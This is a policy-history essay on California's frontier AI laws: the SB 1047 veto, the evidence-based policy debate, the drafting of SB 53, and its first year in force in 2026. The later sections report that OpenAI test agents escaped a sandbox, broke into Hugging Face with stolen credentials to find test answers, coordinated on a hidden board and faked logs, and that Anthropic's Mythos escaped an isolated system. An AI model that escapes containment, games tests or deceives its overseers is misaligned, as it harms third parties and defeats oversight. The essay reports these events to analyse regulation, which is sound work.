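The column on timing shows a problem with Newsom's position. A state cannot base a duty that applies before or during training on a model's measured risk, because nobody can measure the risk until the model exists. If California wanted developers to protect the weights or plan their tests before training, it needed something they could estimate in advance, and computing power was the best candidate. Newsom's standard works much better for rules about release and use.

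The report also favored thresholds that outsiders could verify. It cited a New York law that few companies complied with because they could decide for themselves whether it applied to them. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers capable of training a covered model, but the report did not discuss that provision. It also gave an incomplete account of which models the bill covered, mentioning the $100 million cost threshold but not the requirement of 10^26 operations.

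The working group's criticism about flexibility was fair. It wanted regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number, and SB 1047 would not have let them change even the dollar figure. Nobody on the working group endorsed Newsom's claim that a law for large models would give the public a false sense of security.

### What "evidence-based" meant

Both camps said they wanted evidence-based policy, meaning rules based on empirical findings, but they disagreed about how much evidence was needed before acting. In September 2024, the month of the veto, *A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to develop such policy. Li and Stoica were among its 17 authors, although a Stanford Law School listing names Li only in its citation.

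The proposal, hosted by Stanford RegLab, warns that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks. It lists five priorities: understand the risks better, make AI development more transparent, monitor harm after release, develop defences, and reduce division among AI researchers. Companies held most of the information needed for the second and third priorities, so a government that followed the list might well have needed a law to obtain it, even though the warning reads like an argument for delay.

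Supporters of SB 1047 suspected that the phrase was a polite way of rejecting the bill. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* observed that many people calling for evidence were sceptical of catastrophic risk and implied that it should be ignored until more was known. This described Lofgren's argument fairly, but was less fair to the 17 academics, who had listed research on AI risks as their first priority.

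Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, made the fullest case against waiting for more evidence before regulating. They accepted that evidence was irreplaceable, but argued that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Bias in a hiring program can be detected from thousands of past decisions, but there would be no such record of an engineered pandemic until the first one happened. Requiring observed harm therefore favours action on common, moderate problems over rare and terrible ones, regardless of which are more important.

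They also pointed out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence to delay regulation. The working group used the same two industries as case studies. Tobacco companies had paid to spread doubt about the dangers of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative.

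These precedents are good arguments for disclosure, because in both cases the companies had evidence that the public lacked. They are weaker arguments about the scientists of 2024. Nobody has shown that Li or Stoica was concealing proof of danger, and an honest researcher may ask for more evidence in the same words as a dishonest company. Some commenters on the draft also said that AI developers were more open than tobacco companies had been. Delay looks foolish in hindsight because smoking and carbon dioxide turned out to be harmful, but a fair test would also include feared technologies that proved safe.

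The working group rejected the narrowest definition of evidence and counted simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions. It noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists can predict an explosion because they have a well-tested theory, and the group conceded that the scientific foundations of modern AI were immature. A forecast about AI therefore deserves some weight, but much less than one about a bomb.

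By the summer of 2025 the two sides had moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. All 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal signed the article, and Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer joined them. They wrote that expert disagreement could prompt policymakers to speed up the gathering of evidence. The working group had already cited an earlier version of the article alongside the critique by Casper and colleagues, in support of the same recommendation. Casper and colleagues had likewise written that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study AI risks, and had listed 15 goals for doing so.

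They still differed in emphasis. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. A consensus would help legislators, but if a state must have one before acting, a few determined dissenters can postpone a law indefinitely, as the tobacco companies had tried to do.

### When waiting costs more than acting

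The International AI Safety Report called the problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI abilities could make it too late to respond. Bengio, who led the report, had signed a letter supporting SB 1047 five months earlier, but the report gave weight to both risks.

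Which mistake in the dilemma is worse depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm a law would prevent, and how much the law would cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict safety law would cost $200 million a year. If the feared danger is real, the law would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm a year, and if it isn't, the law would prevent nothing. The law is worth passing if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20 percent, because 20 percent of $1 billion is $200 million. A legislator who puts the chance at 10 percent should therefore wait, and one who puts it at 30 percent should act. If the possible harm were ten times as large, a chance of just over 2 percent would be enough.

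This assumes that the state can correct either mistake later, which is not always true. Nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once a developer has published them, but a developer that holds back a safe model can still publish it next year. Delay is therefore riskier for decisions about releasing very capable open-weight models than for most others. The academics could fairly answer that a year without new models also hinders research, and that companies that get used to secrecy may not become open again.

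The working group argued for acting early partly because first choices tend to last. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and security remained poor after it grew. In 1988 a student's runaway program infected between 5 and 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. But a badly chosen legal threshold or an unworkable duty can also last for decades, which supports the opponents' wish to get the first statute right. The risk of locking in mistakes is an argument for early laws that are easy to revise.

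The report's best numerical precedent was the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study. It estimated that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1 percent of global output a year and that inaction would cost 5 to 20 percent, so even the low estimate for inaction was about five times the cost of acting. Economists could make that comparison because they had climate models. Nobody had comparable estimates of the harm from frontier AI or the cost of regulating it.

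### Whether a law can produce its own evidence

Legislators who disagree about the strict law could still agree on a disclosure law, as the same invented numbers show. Suppose a disclosure law could settle whether the danger was real before the state decided on the strict law. The legislator who thinks the chance is 10 percent would then expect to pass the strict law only one time in ten, for a gain of $800 million each time, so the information is worth $80 million on average. The legislator who thinks it is 30 percent would have passed the strict law anyway, but could now avoid wasting $200 million in the seven cases out of ten where there was no danger, so the information is worth $140 million to this legislator. Both should support a disclosure law that costs less than $80 million.

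Real disclosures would settle much less. They work best when a company already has the information, such as test results, known thefts of model weights or a decision to release a model despite a warning. A law can also help outsiders repeat the tests to see whether the developer's methods were sound. Records of which models companies publish could show whether regulation was discouraging open releases, as opponents had forecast. Neither side had any data on that in 2024.

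Test results can show that a model gives good advice on growing a virus, but not how many people would try to use it. Incident reports cannot be used to estimate how often catastrophes occur if none has happened yet, and a long record without one may mean that the danger is small or that people have been lucky. Near misses are more informative. SB 1047 would have required developers to report stolen weights and failed controls before any harm followed, while the working group's proposal focused on harm after release.

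A disclosure law can also produce paperwork that tells the public little. If developers choose their own tests, they may choose easy ones, and the public may have no way to know. The working group acknowledged the charge of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing, and replied that journalists, academics and officials could use the information to hold them to account. That requires people with the time and skill to read it. A state that passes such a law should also decide in advance which findings would lead it to impose stricter duties or repeal existing ones. Otherwise each side can interpret the disclosures as support for what it already believed.

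California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, quoted Bengio's evidence dilemma on its first page. It also said that Newsom had stressed "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma" when he vetoed SB 1047. Newsom had not used the phrase in his veto message, but this description let the staff present the new bill as an answer to his objection.

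## 2025: how SB 53 was written and passed

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, just over three months after the veto, as a placeholder that only declared an intent to legislate on AI. On 27 February he amended it into a narrow bill containing the parts of SB 1047 that hardly anyone had attacked: protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. It did not require companies to publish safety plans. The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to none on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

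The bill grew after the working group led by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar reported on 17 June. Three weeks later Wiener amended it to require companies to publish safety plans and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about dangerous incidents. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with Wiener's agreement, added yearly audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. By 5 September the audits had been removed, the maximum fine was $1 million and the main duties applied only to much larger companies. In its September analysis, the committee said these cuts were a response to the bill's opponents.

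### What survived from SB 1047

The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as it stood after the July hearing and as signed into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the signed text.

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $100 million | Same computing threshold; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | 2024 objection about start-ups |
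| Safety framework | Written before training, published with redactions | Published "in specific detail" | Published as a description of the company's approach, which it must follow | The report |
| Testing and release | Tests required; no release at unreasonable risk | Disclosure of tests and results | Summaries of the company's own assessments; no ban on release | The report and the academics' doubts about testing |
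| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same deadlines, fewer kinds of incident | The report for the system, business for the cuts |
| Shutdown | Capability required | Disclosure of whether it exists | No provision | 2024 objection |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None; disclosure of outside evaluators' role | Objection that auditing was immature |
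| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, enforced by suits for damages | No such duty | No such duty | 2024 objection |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million per violation | Business objections |

Most of what remained had already been in SB 1047, so the report mainly helped lawmakers choose which parts of the old bill to keep. One new duty requires developers to tell the state if they find that a model has deceived them about how well its safeguards are working. It applies when the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called this requirement a world first.

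The report had little influence on the September cuts. The working group had wanted regulators to be able to replace an outdated threshold, and the July text let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to giving an official that power. Under the final text, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the Legislature must enact them. SB 1047 would have let a state body revise the computing threshold, so Newsom signed a less flexible law than the bill he had vetoed for failing to keep pace with the technology. Lawmakers also dropped the audit requirement, which opponents called premature, although the working group had favoured outside assessment.

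The revenue threshold is odder still. In July the committee quoted the working group's doubts about computing power as a measure of danger, then responded by adding a revenue test, which it credited in its analysis to a proposal by Anthropic. But the working group had cautioned against judging developers by their general size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but earned little would escape most of the law, including the requirement to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses.

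Lawmakers also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. In July, the bill covered any theft of a frontier model's weights, but the final text covers theft only if someone dies or is injured. If a criminal gang copied a model but had not yet used it, the developer would generally not have to report the theft. This change gives up one of the main benefits of incident reporting, the chance to learn from near misses. The committee had quoted the working group on that benefit in July.

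The final law also narrowed the whistleblower provisions, which had been the core of the bill the Senate passed in May. SB 1047 and the July text protected contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found evidence of danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

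SB 53 largely met the 2024 objections about open-weight models. It contains no shutdown requirement, and Wiener's office stressed that it created no new liability for harms caused by AI. Business groups still wanted an explicit exemption for models that others had substantially modified. But because developers had no duty to prevent harm, they had much less to fear from altered copies, and could publish a model's weights as long as they made the required disclosures.

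University researchers might also gain access to CalCompute, but only if the Legislature funded it. The Senate's floor analysis estimated that planning the cluster would cost $2.5 million, not including the computers.

### How lawmakers used the experts

The committee's staff opened their July analysis with Bengio's evidence dilemma but moved it to a later passage in September. In both analyses they quoted the working group's report to justify the bill's main provisions, so the group, which Li co-led, supplied the political authority for a bill whose intellectual case drew on Bengio.

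In 2025 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection handled science better than the committees of 2024, which had not mentioned that scientists disagreed. The staff acknowledged "considerable disagreement among experts" about deceptive AI and cited experiments. In one, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots to see whether people without specialist training could create a pandemic. Within an hour the students had identified four candidate pathogens and got advice on making them.

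The experiments supported the bill less well than the committee implied. The committee described no comparison group of students using only a search engine, although it later quoted the working group's advice to focus on the danger AI adds to existing technology. In another experiment, researchers altered a specialised drug-design system to seek toxic molecules, and it produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in under six hours. That result is better evidence for Newsom's worry about small, specialised models than for SB 53, which covers the largest general-purpose models.

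The law's findings are more cautious than the analyses. They mention the working group twice but name no scientist. The July draft declared that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the enacted version declares only that "there is concern" about such risks. The working group's wording, by contrast, had become stronger between March and June. The law's softer wording made it easier for people who doubted the danger to accept, but it also removed the Legislature's clearest answer to Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an evidentiary basis.

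Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 cited the working group's report. The bill's sponsors called it the foundation of SB 53 but admitted that it endorsed no particular bill. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted it to argue against the revenue threshold and against detailed disclosures that might help attackers. In 2024 each side had cited its own scientists. Now both sides were arguing about a single document, which made the dispute more specific and let legislators check who was quoting it fairly.

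Old habits persisted elsewhere. Chamber of Progress, still opposed, attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the July text did not contain.

The law is only partly "evidence-based" in origin. The bill contained the whistleblower protections and CalCompute more than three months before the report, and most of its other provisions derived from SB 1047. "Evidence-gathering" describes the law's contents better, because it requires companies to disclose their assessments and the state to collect incident reports. The main numbers are not based on new measurements. The computing threshold is the same as SB 1047's, although the working group had accepted such a threshold as a first filter, and neither committee analysis gives an empirical reason for the $500 million revenue figure.

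Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis, and he could now defend SB 53 politically by pointing to one he had commissioned. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), called the report "science-based" and said the law responded to its recommendations. The transparency and incident-reporting provisions did, but the announcement left out where the law departed from the report.

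### Where the scientists of 2024 stood

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes issued a joint statement through the governor's office when Newsom signed the law. They wrote that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report, and that policy should continue to emphasise scientific review. This restrained approval was consistent with Li's criticisms in 2024, because lawmakers had dropped the shutdown requirement and liability provisions she had attacked and kept the public computing cluster.

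Stuart Russell was warmer, urging Newsom to sign the bill in the release that Wiener's office issued after it passed. He repeated the August letter's comparison between AI companies and sandwich shops. He also said that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future, a stronger claim than the Legislature had been willing to put in its findings. Clark Barrett, who co-directed Stanford's Center for AI Safety, called the bill a positive step towards balancing progress and prudence.

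That release does not quote Hinton or Bengio. LeCun, Ng and Stoica do not appear in it or in the committee's September list of opponents, but that list names only organisations, so their absence from it proves little. These scientists may have approved of the bill, lost interest in it or spoken elsewhere. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, registered its support for the bill.

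The University of California did too, although researchers at seven of its campuses had signed the statement against SB 1047. The university's position does not show that those researchers had changed their minds. The university also had an interest in the bill, which required planners to try to place CalCompute there.

On 17 April 2025, Hinton and Bengio joined Russell, Lessig and 17 others in a letter, published by Fathom (2025), that supported another California bill, SB 813. Under Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, the attorney general would accredit private organisations of independent experts to write safety standards and certify AI developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive some legal protection.

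All four professors who wrote the August 2024 letter had therefore endorsed a voluntary scheme less than a year after demanding mandatory tests. That letter had called the risks probable. The new one stressed how hard it was to forecast what AI would be able to do and when, a point that academics opposing SB 1047 had made against the four. Its 21 signers admitted that they might disagree about other policies, which helps explain why the group was so broad. Politico pointed out that it included Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an early and outspoken critic of SB 1047.

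SB 813 addressed Bengio's complaint about companies grading their own homework by having outsiders do the assessing. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* called the bill's controversial reward for taking part an "immunity shield" against claims for injury and property damage. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. The Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill. If a certified model hurt someone, the victim might have found it harder to win compensation, which seems to conflict with the August letter's insistence on accountability. The signers could answer that stronger safety standards would prevent more harm than the lost lawsuits would have.

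The bill that became law was different, so the 2025 letter cannot count as an endorsement of everything in it. In 2026 McNerney proposed a state commission to write voluntary standards, according to his office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. Newsom signed a later version that September. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also from McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework for independent verification under a state agency and does not list legal immunity among its features. Outside assessment, which lawmakers had cut from SB 53, returned a year later as an option for companies.

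### The votes, the companies and the signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8 (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025). SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, so the number of votes against fell by more than half in the Assembly but by only one in the Senate. No senator had voted against the narrow version of SB 53 in May, but eight voted against it once it placed duties on developers.

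Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the company welcomed disclosure rules in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, because it already published most of what SB 53 would require and its rivals would have to do the same.

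Nine business groups registered opposition, though four of them opposed the bill only if Wiener did not amend it further. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not register positions, but trade associations for large technology companies did. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition thanked Wiener for his recent changes but still considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In his signing statement he called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener thanked the administration for helping to refine the bill, and said he had not received that kind of help in 2024.

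Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He had objected that a law for the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and the Chamber of Commerce quoted that passage against SB 53 in July. Yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold. The Legislature even conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks. Newsom could have replied that a disclosure law promises less protection and so creates less false confidence. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the objection was serious enough to stop SB 1047 but not SB 53.

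Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 only modestly supports the idea that he had really been waiting for evidence in 2024 and that his advisers' report changed his mind. He approved a frontier-model law after they reported, despite objections from business groups. But those groups had already defeated the audits and the larger fines, and a leading developer supported the bill, so signing it took far less political courage than signing SB 1047 would have.

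### Too weak, or a first step?

Staff of the committee that approved SB 53 made some of the best arguments that it is too weak. In July they compared developers without independent oversight to students grading their own exams, and wrote that safe development would "necessarily require third-party verification". In September, after the audits had been removed from the bill, the committee passed it anyway by 12 votes to 1. The staff now called the approach "very light-touch" and the enforcement much more lenient than SB 1047's.

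SB 53's main weakness is that it requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but sets no minimum standard for the commitments in it. A company that commits to demanding tests can be fined for skipping them, so promising less reduces the risk of a fine. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine for each violation is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

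Supporters replied that the state needed information before it could write stricter rules well. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, said in the release from Wiener's office that SB 53 would give policymakers evidence for their decisions. Jessica Newman, who studied AI risk management at Berkeley, expected the disclosures to reveal signs of threats in time. Public frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies disclose their safety plans in more detail, but privately to a government agency.

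This reply works less well for models that a company uses only internally. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which must keep them confidential. Secrecy may protect sensitive details from attackers, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking assessments of some of the most advanced systems.

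The August letter, which Russell and three others wrote, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum", TIME reported. SB 53 falls short of that standard because it has neither SB 1047's mandatory tests nor its duty of reasonable care. Russell could still support the new law consistently, since a person may prefer a weak law to none. The Legislature stated that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, which the law does not require them to do. It scheduled a yearly review of which developers the law should cover, but not of whether disclosure is enough.

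## 2026: SB 53 in force and the 2024 forecasts checked

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from its research network and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. California had created a system for reporting dangerous AI incidents, but OpenAI was not required to use it for this one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

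### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting gap

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, then broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

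At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the relevant clause, which covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the CalMatters transcript, Jacqui Irwin opened the hearing. She had asked in June 2024 what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known.

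An official could have argued that OpenAI had to report under the clause on models that deceive their developers, which does not require an injury and excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, and OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. But KQED read the law as excluding this kind of evaluation, and Snow's office evidently did not read it more broadly.

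The gap was largely deliberate, because legislators had narrowed the reporting duty in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) linked the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because that bill did not require an injury. If the models were large enough to be covered and their escape raised the risk of a critical harm, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

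It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk made an exception for reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. A good auditor might have noticed the weak sandbox, but would have been checking compliance with a protocol that OpenAI had written.

### What the law has produced

The most visible products of SB 53 are the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Companies published such documents before the law required them, so the law is better judged by whether the public can now hold companies to them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

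*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tests how much those explanations reveal. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and checked whether each company's own account would tell a reader what had changed. For the eight revisions that came with an account, the account did not let a reader identify 64 percent of the material changes. That figure falls to 30 percent if naming the general type of commitment counts as disclosing the change. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

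One of Google DeepMind's thresholds became less specific when the company revised it. The earlier version covered models that substantially accelerate AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

The law does not seem to have made revisions clearer. The share of unidentifiable changes was 60 percent in the three revisions before it took effect and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, and language models did much of the coding, with no human coder independent of Zhu. The pattern does fit a weakness in the statute, which requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list the changes. Zhu also found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained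 44 material changes. If the 30-day duty applied to xAI, that finding is hard to reconcile with it.

Less is known about the reports that go to the state. Through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES accepts incident reports and companies' summaries, normally quarterly, of the risks from models they use internally. Both are confidential, and the page does not give the number received. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose about internal use. The state will begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

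Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator whose committee had approved the bill, said at the August hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The law has yielded little public evidence of the kind it was meant to gather. Most of what people know about the July attack came from other sources. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it themselves. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked. The attorney general's investigation brought out OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other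 Equitable Relief*.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more hopeful. It presents SB 53 as a response to Bengio's evidence dilemma and a "critical first step", but adds that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. How California fixes this matters to other states too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having also enacted frontier AI laws. New York adopted California's definition of an incident, so its law probably has the same gap.

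### Enforcement and federal challenges

Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September, his office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month it subpoenaed OpenAI. It sued the company on 16 November.

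The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices, Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

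SB 53 could still matter to the dispute because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were in its published framework, breaking them may also have violated SB 53.

Four nonprofits filed a broader suit that month, also under unfair competition law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

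Federal officials explored ways to override state AI laws. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its regulatory powers to do so. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft national framework, and the White House published another two days later. AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026), a volunteer-style digest and not a strong source, describes federal provisions that would displace state laws.

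Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October the companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. SB 53 was still law in November, when Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement it.

Some safety advocates feared that Congress would copy SB 53 instead of abolishing it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complained that officials had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 support this criticism fairly well.

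### Were the dangers hypothetical?

In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge within years. Lofgren called such risks hypothetical, and LeCun and Ng dismissed the people who feared them. The forecast by the bill's supporters has held up better for cyberattacks and loss of control.

The evidence of capability is strong. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, and let them use it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. KQED reported that a researcher had challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model succeeded, then went further and built a multistep route to the wider internet. The restriction shows that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how much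 harm the model would have done if anyone could use it.

In the Hugging Face attack, the models harmed another company rather than only showing a capability in a test. The published accounts describe stolen credentials and a breached database, which is far short of what SB 1047 defined as a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The evidence that models could help people make biological weapons still comes from tests and the companies' own assessments, as it did in 2025.

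Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that autonomous attacks were not a distant fantasy, but the catastrophes he wrote his bill to prevent have not happened.

The August letter's claim that such risks were "probable" is harder to judge because the letter gave no number or date. Companies now describe the dangers in similar terms. The nonprofits' complaint quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is, since a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose every conceivable risk, but it does make the dangers harder to dismiss as "science fiction".

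General incident counts do not help much in checking the forecasts either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But people also used AI much more over those years, and the count is not limited to catastrophic risks.

The four professors had also predicted that rejecting SB 1047's basic measures would look even more clearly mistaken within a year. By August 2025, the working group had reported growing evidence of danger, but the Hugging Face attack did not happen until almost a year later. Politicians still disagree about whether rejecting the bill was a mistake. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, calls the veto a mistake, while Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill.

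### Could anyone measure the danger?

The academics who opposed SB 1047 had called capability assessment unscientific, and the Hugging Face attack gives them some support. OpenAI was trying to measure its models' hacking skill, and the models went looking for the answers. If they had succeeded unnoticed, a high score might have reflected cheating. But to cheat, they had to find an unknown flaw, escape a closed network and break into another company, so the failed test still demonstrated their hacking skill convincingly.

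Tests can show danger more easily than safety, as was already clear in 2024. Mythos's escape was therefore informative, whereas a failed attempt would have proved little. The academics were right that the methods were immature, but they went too far if they meant the results would be worthless.

Both camps argued about whether safety tests would be accurate and affordable, but hardly asked whether running them would be safe. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a law requires more testing but doesn't require secure laboratories, the tests could create some of the danger they are meant to detect.

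### Were smaller models just as dangerous?

Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. The best-known cases of 2026 suggest the opposite. OpenAI first attributed the Hugging Face attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Its August investigation identified an internal research model as the main driver, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Mythos was also among the most capable models. But neither case provides much evidence about specialised models trained on biological data, which were the best example for Newsom's argument.

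Newsom's forecast is almost impossible to refute, because he said only that small models "may" become as dangerous as large ones. But it now looks like a poor reason to veto a law about the largest models, since the largest developers' most capable systems caused the problems that led legislators to revisit the subject.

### Who should answer for the harm?

LeCun and Ng had argued that the law should hold users responsible for what they do with a model. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer's own agents did the damage during a test, with no malicious user involved. This supports Wiener's case for placing duties on developers before release.

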